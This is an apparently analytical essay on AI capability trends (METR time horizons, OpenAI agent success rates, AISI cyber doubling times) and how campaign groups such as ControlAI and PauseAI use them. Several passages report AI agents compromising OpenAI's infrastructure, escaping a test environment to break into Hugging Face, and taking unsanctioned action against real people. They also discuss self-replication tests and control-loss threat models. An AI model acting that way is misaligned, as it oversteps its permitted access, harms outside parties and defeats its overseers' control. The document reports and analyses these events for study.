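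Two bands are weak evidence for the slower pace, however, because the 80% horizon is far shorter than the tasks they cover. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and at 37% it would have been less than 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 19 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly coincidence, since his figure includes an adjustment and this one does not. Naam has more data because OpenAI's charts cover several bands, but small errors can still greatly change any 80% estimate when the curve is this flat.

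At 50% success, the gap has hardly widened. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, is 12 hours, which is 14 times OpenAI's horizon for March. Its horizon for Astra is 40 hours, or 18 times OpenAI's for October. The two ratios differ by a third of a doubling, well within METR's margin of error. The comparison is rough, because Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's model and METR changed its tasks in between, but it suggests that the widening gap Naam found mainly reflects reliability.

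### Changing tasks, impossible requests and faster experts

OpenAI's staff delegated different tasks in October than in March. The Russian article reports that agents' running time per researcher grew 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day. With that much growth, staff must have begun delegating tasks they would previously have done themselves or not at all.

A change in the mix of delegated tasks could raise the overall success rate without any improvement in the models. Suppose staff delegate only the monitoring of training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and code for serving models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring rises from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%. OpenAI's September post describes notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates.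 It also describes staff delegating more ambitious work, which would lower the overall rate. Without success rates for the same kind of task in both months, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

Naam bases his claim about slow growth on the period from June to October, which was also unusual at OpenAI. On 20 July, the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used in training. From 7 August, it allowed staff to run Astra only in more secure environments. These restrictions may have kept staff from using its best model for some everyday tasks, but OpenAI gives no figures for their effect on success rates.

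Impossible tasks affect the results most at high success rates. If nobody could have completed 10% of the tasks, the best possible score would be 90%. Dividing October's rates by 0.9 and refitting the curve raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would be 44 minutes. Naam writes that the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions. This seems right for the level of performance, since his projection of 8.8 hours is still 12 times as long as 44 minutes. But the exact factor of 33 between his projection and the 16-minute horizon deserves little weight.

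The speed of the humans in the comparison could explain much more of the gap. METR's testers did not know the code, and in METR's comparison such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a 16-minute task in its records might take one of METR's testers between 80 minutes and almost five hours. In September, OpenAI described the bands only as the time a human would take, without saying how well that person knows the code. *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog review of METR's paper, adds that a person who knew the code but not the technique could be slower than METR's testers.

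Naam allows for a difference of up to ten times and argues that the gaps are much larger. Dividing them by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or about two doublings, which would take seven to nine months at the index's recent pace. His argument that the benchmark charts mislead about the present therefore depends heavily on how much faster OpenAI's and Google's experts are than METR's testers.

Both companies' results are also self-reported. OpenAI chose the classifier, the exclusions and the bands, and outsiders cannot examine the sessions. It has a commercial interest in showing rapid progress, but it also has reasons to show that people remain in control of its research. Still, a company trying only to impress customers would not publish such low rates on core engineering work. Naam praises OpenAI's openness and says he used little Anthropic data because Anthropic has released nothing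 as detailed. He calls it irresponsible that Anthropic removed the most compelling evidence from METR's study of its pace.

### What METR and the AI 2027 authors had already conceded

Naam notes that METR knew its testers differed from experts, and that AI 2027 had warned of a gap between benchmark times and real ones. METR's strongest answer is Kwa's earlier point that a constant error leaves the growth rate unchanged. OpenAI's 50% horizon is fairly consistent with a constant error, but the 80% horizon may not be.

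The AI Futures Project's November forecasts already relied more on METR's study of Anthropic than on time horizons. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as saying after that study that the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all". Naam's comparison undermines the original scenario's chart more than it undermines this newer argument.

Agents can also speed up research without being reliable, because a researcher can run several at once and keep only the results that pass a check. Infobae reports that two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at the same time during peak use. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll shows that staff value the agents, but people have overestimated their own gains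 from AI before. A low 80% horizon is stronger evidence that AI can't do research without human supervision than that it can't greatly speed up research that people still direct.

The commentator Richard Hanania had faced the objection that METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench all show exponential growth and so point to very short timelines. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he cites Naam's chart as a sign that such graphs can mislead.

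### Finished software that still needs a scientist

An agent can complete a task without producing a usable result. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarises a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects, mostly in biology, in which research groups used agents to repair or rebuild ageing software.

In one large project, Claude Code and Codex took turns as developer and reviewer while they moved about 10,000 lines of an immunology program to a different machine-learning library. Another team rebuilt STAR, a widely used program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where fragments of genetic material belong in a genome. On 10,000 short fragments from yeast, the new version matched the original more than 99.8% of the time. A third project combined 15 quality-control tools into one program and cut the running time on a large dataset from more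 than 15 hours to 15 minutes.

These results are closer to finished work than a benchmark score is, and the projects were much larger than the tasks in OpenAI's bands. But the team could check the rebuilt programs by comparing their output with that of the old ones, which is usually not possible in new research. The review of METR's paper calls this kind of check a test oracle and describes whether one exists as the most important question to ask about any month-long task given to an AI.

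The agents were unreliable at judging whether their own work was scientifically correct. Much of the researchers' effort moved from writing code to verifying it. The field report, which OpenAI helped to write, had no control group, so it gives no estimate of how often such projects fail or how much of a scientist's time the agents save once checking is included.

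## ControlAI's use of capability trends

Disputes over doubling times and success rates are mostly among researchers. Lawmakers and the public more often hear about AI progress from campaign groups, which must turn a technical trend into a reason to act. ControlAI, a UK non-profit, argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which it regards as a threat to human survival. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, previously worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

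### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI (2026) sees lack of awareness as the main obstacle to preventing superintelligence. It argues that governments won't commit money, political will and diplomatic leverage to prevention until they understand the danger. Its long-term goal is a coalition of countries that treat the development of superintelligence much as they treat nuclear proliferation, with national bans, inspections and sanctions.

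ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. As lgonza describes it, the group drafts policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It then explains the risk to everyone involved in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and asks each of them to take a public position. In the UK, staff wrote to parliamentarians they had never met, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a statement and later to act in parliament.

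ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence rather than slow AI progress in general. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, replied that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. On this view, the case for a ban depends on whether companies could build superintelligence and whether anyone could control it, while the speed of progress mainly determines how soon governments have to decide.

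### From a rising line to human extinction

ControlAI set out the whole argument in *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?*, an animated film it made with the video producer Rational Animations. Miotti and Arthur Frost, a writer at Rational Animations, adapted the script from The Compendium, an online text about the extinction risk from AI.

The narrator draws a line of AI capability over time. In 2019, GPT-2 could answer short factual questions and do small calculations. By 2022, GPT-3.5 could tell stories and write simple software, and by 2025 models could pass PhD-level exams and write entire applications. The narrator then extends the line to superintelligence, and it becomes much steeper once AI builds AI without human help. "Incomprehensible machine gods" are at the top of the chart, and by that point humanity has probably gone extinct.

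The argument can be reconstructed as seven premises:

| | Premise | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI became far more capable between 2019 and 2025. | Measured trend |
| 2 | If companies carry on, AI will become able to do anything a person can do on a computer (the film's definition of AGI). | Extrapolation of the trend |
| 3 | AGI can do AI research, so each generation of AI will build a better one, and progress will speed up. | Claimed mechanism |
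| 4 | AI systems work fast, copy easily and share improvements, so they will soon surpass all of humanity combined. | Claimed mechanism |
| 5 | They will go on improving until they approach the limits set by physics. | Claimed mechanism |
| 6 | Nobody knows how to make AI that is more capable than people do what people want. | View about control |
| 7 | Such an AI would wipe out humanity through indifference, while pursuing aims of its own. | View about control |

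The film concludes that extinction is the default outcome if people keep building AI as they do now, but that they can still avoid it by stopping or slowing down until they know how to keep control.

A capability trend can support only the first two premises. Premise 5 is unnecessary, because humanity could lose control to an AI far below the physical limits. Even if premise 1 is secure, the conclusion still needs premises 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 all to be true. Someone who gives each of these five a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all five are true at 59%. At 80% each it is 33%, and at 70% each it is 17%. Calling extinction the default, meaning more likely than not, requires an average confidence of at least 87% across the five premises.

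This calculation shows that confidence in the trend cannot make up for doubts about control. It doesn't give the total risk, since AI could also cause a catastrophe in ways that the film leaves out. It also doesn't refute the case for a ban, because a 17% chance of extinction would be an extraordinary risk to accept.

### A line with no scale

The line in the film has no unit. Translating a phrase, telling a story and imitating a voice are different abilities, and the film doesn't explain how to measure the distance between them. METR's time horizons, which confirm premise 1 for software, could have supplied a real scale in that domain, but viewers can't check the slope from what the film shows them.

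Most short-term forecasts calculate a date from a present level, a threshold and a doubling time. The film has no scale for measuring capability, so it gives none of these. On when all this would happen, the narrator says "We're not sure". He says AGI will arrive "eventually, and maybe quite soon", and that superintelligence might not take long after that. This is compatible with AGI in 2027 or in 2060.

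Viewers also cannot check the claim that the line will become steeper once AI helps to build AI, because a bend in an unlabelled line might come entirely from the choice of scale. Comparing the Epoch Capabilities Index with METR's chart shows this.

ControlAI left out dates and so avoided the kind of misunderstanding that AI 2027 caused by putting a year in its title. But the film ends with an urgent appeal, in which the narrator warns that "we're approaching the cliff fast" and that time is running out. The film contains no measurement of speed to support these claims.

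### The reply to the objection that progress will hit a wall

The film answers two doubts about premise 2. One is that AI does not really think. The narrator replies that only performance matters, since a chess program beats the world champion whether or not it understands chess. This is a good reply because the rest of the argument depends on what AI can do.

Other people expect progress to stall. The narrator accepts that this may happen but says it is very hard to know when. For years, people have predicted limits in chess, open-ended conversation and complex images, and they keep being wrong.

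That record has grown since then. For example, the sigmoid forecast by Ge and colleagues failed, and AI achieved a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. Anyone who now predicts that AI progress will soon stall should explain why this prediction is better than the earlier ones.

However, failed predictions of a wall are only weak evidence that the trend will last as long as premise 2 requires, though they are good evidence that critics cannot time its end. If progress stops in 2030, every prediction of an earlier stop will have failed, just as it would have if progress never stopped. Under Lindy's Law, a seven-year-old trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years, but nobody knows whether that would be long enough for premise 2.

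The narrator also mentions only the forecasters who expected too little progress. Others expected too much. The scenario in AI 2027, for example, had AI progressing faster in 2025 than it did. The choice between a wall and no wall is too simple, because progress could slow without stopping. If it fell to half its present speed, governments would have twice as long to prepare.

The film gives two further reasons to expect AGI. The first is that, according to fundamental principles of computation, a sufficiently large model should be able to do any intellectual task that people can. Even if this is true, it shows only that AGI is possible, because "sufficiently large" could mean larger than anyone can afford to build. The second is that some of the world's most valuable companies are spending tens of billions of dollars trying to build it. This spending is a better reason to expect progress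 over the next few years, but it doesn't guarantee AGI.

### The premises about AI research and control

Premise 3 follows almost directly from the film's definition of AGI, because an AI that can do every task a person can do on a computer can do AI research. The difficulty is therefore in reaching AGI, and METR found far shorter time horizons on tasks that involve operating a computer screen than on software tasks. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI already speeds up some research. But faster research does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because a million copies of an AI researcher would add a great deal of labour but no chips for experiments.

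For premise 4, the film cites tasks on which AI reached human level more than five years ago and has kept improving, such as board games, face recognition and some medical diagnoses. These examples are good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit for AI. But they are all tasks with verifiable results, unlike research judgement, where AI has made less progress.

Premises 6 and 7 need a different kind of evidence, because measuring what AI can do does not establish what goals it will have or whether people can restrain it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, includes some measurements of control. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined. Breaking through one model's safeguards for certain malicious requests took experts 40 times as much effort as it had for another model released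 six months earlier. Models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI had no evidence at that time of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

Later incidents made the part of premise 6 about the present more convincing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* recounts. AISI then reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. These cases show that developers and testers don't reliably control the AI they already have, but not that nobody will know how to control superintelligence by the time it exists. That depends on how quickly safety research advances compared with capability,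 and the film shows a trend only for capability.

The film supports premise 7 with an analogy in which people building a skyscraper destroy an ant hill because it is in the way, without hating the ants. This shows how indifference could be fatal, but ants had no part in designing people, whereas an AI's developers at least try to shape its aims. The analogy therefore works only if premise 6 is already true.

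### An eight-month doubling time from a UK government body

AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling about every eight months. In a January 2026 post, ControlAI presented eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time.

The estimate comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025. AISI applied METR's method to its own cybersecurity tasks, but used experts' estimates of how long each task would take a human specialist. The 50% time horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025.

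These rounded figures are consistent with the published rate. An increase from exactly ten minutes to one hour in 28 months would mean a doubling every 11 months, but the true starting value was lower and the final value higher. An increase from seven minutes to 80, for example, would mean a doubling every eight months.

ControlAI's wording matches the detailed part of the report, where AISI gives a doubling time of roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound". AISI left this qualification out of its executive summary. The government also left it out of the headline findings of its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, where it wrote that the length of "some cyber tasks" was roughly doubling every eight months.

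An upper bound of eight months on the doubling time means that task length was doubling at least once every eight months, and perhaps more often. The bound is a judgement, not a mathematical limit. AISI thought its tests generally understated what models could do. If they understated the newest models most, the measured trend would be too slow, and the true doubling time would be shorter than eight months. But the task lengths were experts' estimates, and errors in those could make the measured doubling time too long or too short.

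AISI also wrote that nobody should read the report as a forecast. It still thought the trend could plausibly lead to AGI in the coming years, which is a cautious version of the film's premise 2. The doubling time is useful evidence of rapid progress in a dangerous field, but it does not measure how far away superintelligence is, because no length of cyber task corresponds to superintelligence.

### AISI's estimates and tests later in 2026

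The eight-month figure was soon out of date. In February 2026, a month after ControlAI's post, AISI internally estimated a much shorter doubling time. It published that estimate in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, along with results for two new models.

| Date of estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months, for models since late 2024 |
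| May 2026 | 80% | No new figure, but two new models were well ahead of both trends |

A doubling time of eight months multiplies task length by 2.8 over one year, while one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Part of the change probably comes from the choice of period, since the February estimate starts with the arrival of reasoning models, as METR's faster trends do. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results.

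The new models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI had put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Seven months of growth would raise that to 29 minutes at the older rate and 45 minutes at the newer, faster rate. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time, but even at the newer rate, a model would have needed a horizon of almost three hours in September to reach eight hours by April.

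By then the test could hardly measure the best models. It had only six long tasks, and AISI had few human timings for them. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without this cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI said its curve was not a prediction or a fixed law, and it could not say whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

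AISI had listed no newer time-horizon estimate on its blog by late October. Its next major cyber result came from a "range", a simulated computer network that a model has to break into. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, and that OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the test had been expected to remain unsolved until 2027, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

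GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra, so the five-hour figure in some news reports probably refers to its fastest run. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one.

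They also had several advantages. AISI had switched off their safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

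AISI now says there is no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down. This goes further than its earlier refusals to forecast, but a new doubling time cannot be calculated from the Zero Energy range. A model either completes a range or fails, and AISI has not published a human completion time that would place Zero Energy on the old scale. The result shows that the best models have passed a difficult threshold since the summer, but not by how much.

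The later evidence strengthens ControlAI's claim that cyber capability is growing quickly. ControlAI also served its readers well by keeping the words "upper bound", since those who understood the term knew that progress might be faster. A reader who took eight months as the most likely figure would have badly underestimated the models of spring 2026.

The group's later articles rely less on trend lines. In August, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cited OpenAI's admission that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger rating in the company's safety framework. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act instead of waiting for another warning shot. A company's danger rating or an escaped AI agent is easier to explain than a doubling time and involves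 no extrapolation, but neither indicates how long governments have to act.

### Results with lawmakers

ControlAI has reached a large number of politicians with a small staff. Most of the published figures come from the group itself:

| Result | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers briefed in all countries | 279 | March 2026 |
| US congressional offices briefed | more than 90 | March 2026 |
| Messages from constituents to UK and US lawmakers | more than 160,000 | January 2026 |
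| UK lawmakers who signed the statement | 125 | May 2026 |
| Debates in the House of Lords | 2 | January 2026 |

ControlAI also credits its work with a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian parliament.

The count of 125 signatories in sixteen months appears in an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who took their data from ControlAI's impact report, its website and its staff. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on their draft. The writers call this an obvious potential conflict of interest and published their analysis so that others could criticise it. They conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding.

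The signatories include 93 members of the UK parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work, starting with no parliamentary contacts. Roughly half of the politicians they briefed who were not already supporters went on to sign. That rate would probably be lower among all politicians, because those who agree to meet a campaign group are likely to be more open to its message.

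The assessment ranks ControlAI at or near the top of nine British campaigns for speed of recruitment, but the ranking depends on who is counted. Among members of the Commons alone, the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, was faster. It signed up 87 in about 12 months, or seven a month, while ControlAI signed up about 46 in 16 months, or three a month. The People's Pledge had a familiar cause, a sympathetic press and majority support in the polls, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for a new and strange-sounding issue.

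Turning support into law has been harder. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

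In September, Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Private members' bills rarely become law, and without government support this one is unlikely to get far.

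The bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as AI that can seriously damage national security by making the relevant human authorities ineffective. This definition already assumes part of the film's argument about control, because any AI that meets it is dangerous. The open question is whether anyone will build such a system, and no existing benchmark measures how close one is.

### Whether the trend persuaded anyone

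None of these results shows that a capability trend changed a lawmaker's mind. The statement that the 125 signed contains no trend, doubling time or date. It cites warnings from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A politician could have signed because they trusted the experts or wanted to hold the government to its promise. The statement also doesn't mention a ban, so its signatories have not all endorsed ControlAI's main demand.

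Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the House of Lords, explains why he wants an international moratorium on superintelligence in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He cites the race between companies and warnings from Anthropic's chief executive and the head of the security service MI5. He also cites AISI's December 2025 report, but for its warning that people could irreversibly lose control of AI, not for its eight-month figure. Other supporters may have had different reasons, but Hunt's article shows that a lawmaker can reach ControlAI's position without relying on a growth rate.

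Any effect of the trend argument would be hard to separate from the effects of other events around the same time. Sobel introduced his bill after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, and Miotti credited an Anthropic engineer's resignation with alerting lawmakers around the world.

ControlAI could test the argument by including a trend chart in some briefings, chosen at random, and leaving it out of others. With 80 lawmakers in each group and about half of them signing, the trial would reliably detect only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more in the share who sign, so detecting a smaller effect would take more meetings.

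## Warnings by other groups, with and without dates

ControlAI and several other campaign groups avoid naming a year. Readers can judge how far a warning depends on a forecast by asking whether the group would make the same demand if forecasters expected superintelligence in 2045 instead of 2028. Zvi applies a similar test to plans for dealing with AI, and considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if the crucial events come later.

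### PauseAI

PauseAI is a community of volunteers, coordinated by a non-profit, that wants governments to pause the development of superhuman AI. Its page *Timelines to AGI* lists three estimates. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gives a weak form of AGI a 50% chance by 2027. Yoshua Bengio's 90% interval runs from 2028 to 2043, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's range runs from 2028 to 2053. PauseAI concedes that past expert predictions were too optimistic, but concludes that, with extinction at stake, people should "act as if AGI could be developed in the next few months".

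None of the three estimates has a central date within the next few months. A 90% interval that starts in 2028 normally leaves about a 5% chance of an earlier date, and PauseAI's argument depends on such small chances. Its phrase "the next few months" is therefore a rule for acting under uncertainty rather than a forecast, so the group could repeat it every year without being wrong.

PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think* (about 2024) relies more on trends. It argues that chips, data and algorithms are all improving and that the gains multiply. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT on 10,000 chips, while Meta planned to have 600,000, each ten times as fast, which alone would give 600 times as much computing power. But faster growth in inputs doesn't show how fast capability will grow. Epoch AI's capability index has risen in a nearly straight line while developers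 have kept multiplying their computing power.

In the article, PauseAI calls it "entirely possible" that larger models alone would bring dangerous capabilities within a year or two. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a little after that period ended, so the warning looks reasonable in hindsight, but nobody can score it because PauseAI gave no probability. PauseAI also claims that weak AGI already existed, because GPT-4 met two of the four conditions in the Metaculus question and the other two seemed within reach. That claim is hard to reconcile with the group's own list, where weak AGI is still a forecast.

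PauseAI (2024) sets no date in its demand for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would last "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. Such a pause would make sense whether superintelligence was 5 or 25 years away, but the demand to start immediately depends more on timing. If forecasters could confidently rule out superintelligence before 2060, a government might reasonably fund safety research first and pause later. Every current frontier model is far more powerful than GPT-4, so the pause would now stop the training of all their successors.

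### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they decline to give a date, writing that they "do not pretend to be able to make hard calls". They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote a letter in 1939 warning the US government about nuclear weapons. Szilard was right that such weapons were possible, but he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready for testing in six years.

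The comparison supports their claim that people can foresee a technology without knowing when it will arrive. But Szilard is a favourable example, because the technology he foresaw came quickly. Physicists also foresaw commercial fusion power many decades ago, and it still doesn't exist. A government that hears a correct but undated warning has to prepare for the technology to arrive soon or many decades later.

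Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that forecasters keep being surprised by how fast AI improves. They cite the Metaculus forecast for the first truly general AI in three successive years. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give an earlier and a later value for what appears to be the same question:

| Date of forecast | Predicted arrival of general AI | Years away |
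|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2062 | 42 |
| 2021 | 2049 | 28 |
| 2022 | 2037 | 15 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 10 |
| April 2026 | 2032 | 6 |

The predicted date moved 29 years closer between 2020 and 2023, but only one year closer between 2023 and April 2026. The large surprises that Yudkowsky and Soares describe happened around the release of ChatGPT. Since then, this group of forecasters has mostly kept to its date, even though AI became much better at mathematics and programming.

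MIRI's demand hardly depends on timing. Aaron Scher, who works on the institute's treaty proposal, explains why in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* The aim is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, "but we also don't know where the line is", so he prefers to stop soon instead of continuing to the edge. Under the proposal, countries would hold back until they could develop superintelligence safely. A later arrival of superintelligence would help, because it would leave more time to negotiate. The proposal would fail if Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong to say they know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous.

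### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, made the best-known early demand for a pause. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describe the pause as a six-month halt to training models larger than GPT-4, while other AI research could continue.

A pause of fixed length is more sensitive to timing than one that ends when a condition is met. At METR's long-run pace, six months is less than one doubling of the time horizon. A six-month pause could matter a great deal if dangerous AI were a year away, but it would make almost no difference if dangerous AI were 20 years away, unless governments used the time to set up lasting rules.

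The Future of Life Institute has also extrapolated from improvements in benchmarks and computing. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* concludes that "all signs point to AIs eventually outperforming humans across the board", unless something derails the trends. It states Moore's law as a doubling every year, while O'Neill and colleagues use the more usual figure of about two years. Over a decade, doubling every year gives a 1,000-fold increase, and doubling every two years gives a 32-fold one. An error of that size would make a dated forecast badly wrong, but the institute's conclusion holds at either rate because it gives no date. Without a date, the argument also gives a government no reason to act this year instead of in ten years.

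The AI Futures Project does publish dates, and its demand for a slowdown depends on them more. In July 2026 it called for a slower research timeline, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that delay gives society more time to prepare. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take many years, "maybe a decade or so". If superintelligence were 15 years away even without a slowdown, slowing research would change little, but the demands for transparency and shared power would still apply.

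### How METR's chart reached the public

Witkin reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly reposted screenshots of METR's chart of the trend, and that the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang said the chart first introduced many people to the case that AI will be a big deal.

Soon after METR's chart appeared in 2025, people widely took the paper as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The article argues that the paper reveals little about AGI and even provides evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR had projected that AI would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate, and readers turned this into a date by which AI would replace most remote workers.

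*Faster Than Oversight*, Globaia's online collection of charts about AI risk, makes the common mistake of describing the time horizon as how long AI agents "can work autonomously". The chart with this description also gives the correct definition and METR's warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A careful reader could work out what the 17-hour figure means, but someone who looks only at the large "autonomous work horizon" at the top would not.

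### METR's Anthropic study on the 80,000 Hours podcast

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers and publishes a podcast about AI risk, presented METR's study of Anthropic to a general audience in November 2026. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, called it possibly the scariest AI report she had ever read. She nevertheless kept most of the qualifications:

| METR's caveat | In Rodriguez's account |
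|---|---|
| The true acceleration could be 1.3 or 3 times | Kept, with both figures |
| The result applies to well-specified tasks | Kept, and described as the biggest caveat |
| Anthropic removed most of the best evidence | Kept, with the consequence that the public must trust METR |
| METR has little confidence that progress will meet no bottleneck | Kept |
| Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors | Kept |
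| AI mostly assists human researchers | Kept in the text, but the heading is "AI is now building AI twice as fast" |
| The 80% share due to AI is very uncertain | Weakened to "best guess" |
| Other analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times | Replaced by the claim that almost every version gave about twice |

The last row shows the most serious change. Most of METR's analyses may well have given results near 2, but a listener would not guess that one found almost no acceleration. Rodriguez also reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, but does not mention that, according to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its own estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low.

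Rodriguez includes a strong objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs tend to produce a single jump in ability. If the analysis allows for that jump, Anthropic's pace is only about 1.4 times the old one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. He may be right, but nobody outside the project can check. Rodriguez also mentions the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who used public data to test whether Anthropic had only been catching up. He expected to find a problem but was convinced by METR's result.

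She concludes, correctly, that AI is helping to build better AI whether the factor is 1.4 or 2.5, but a forecast date depends on the size of the factor. If Anthropic's old pace was 15 index points a year, a factor of 1.4 gives 21 points a year, and a threshold 45 points away takes 26 months to reach. It takes 19 months at the 29 points a year in METR's chart.

She chooses her illustrations less carefully than her numbers. To explain what two years of progress in one year means, she says that AI helped to solve a mathematical problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. But she later mentions METR's observation that AI's scores in mathematics had not started rising much faster. She suggests that the scores may be missing something. If so, her example illustrates a gap in the measurements rather than the doubling that METR measured.

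Rodriguez also imagines two years of progress taking six months, then three months, then six weeks, or about 4, 8 and 17 times the old pace. According to thezvi, METR saw a significant risk of further acceleration, but Rodriguez gives no dates for her steps, so listeners can't tell whether she means 2027 or much later.

Her account is a fairly faithful summary with an alarming frame. She also reports that Anthropic, in its latest share-offering document, says it has now crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models. This news makes her alarm easier to understand.

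### "5000 times more capable"

O'Neill and colleagues, who are economists and sustainability researchers, argue that advanced AI is riskier when it is built in an economy devoted to growth. To show how quickly AI is improving, they extend METR's trend and conclude that by 2030 AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable" than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

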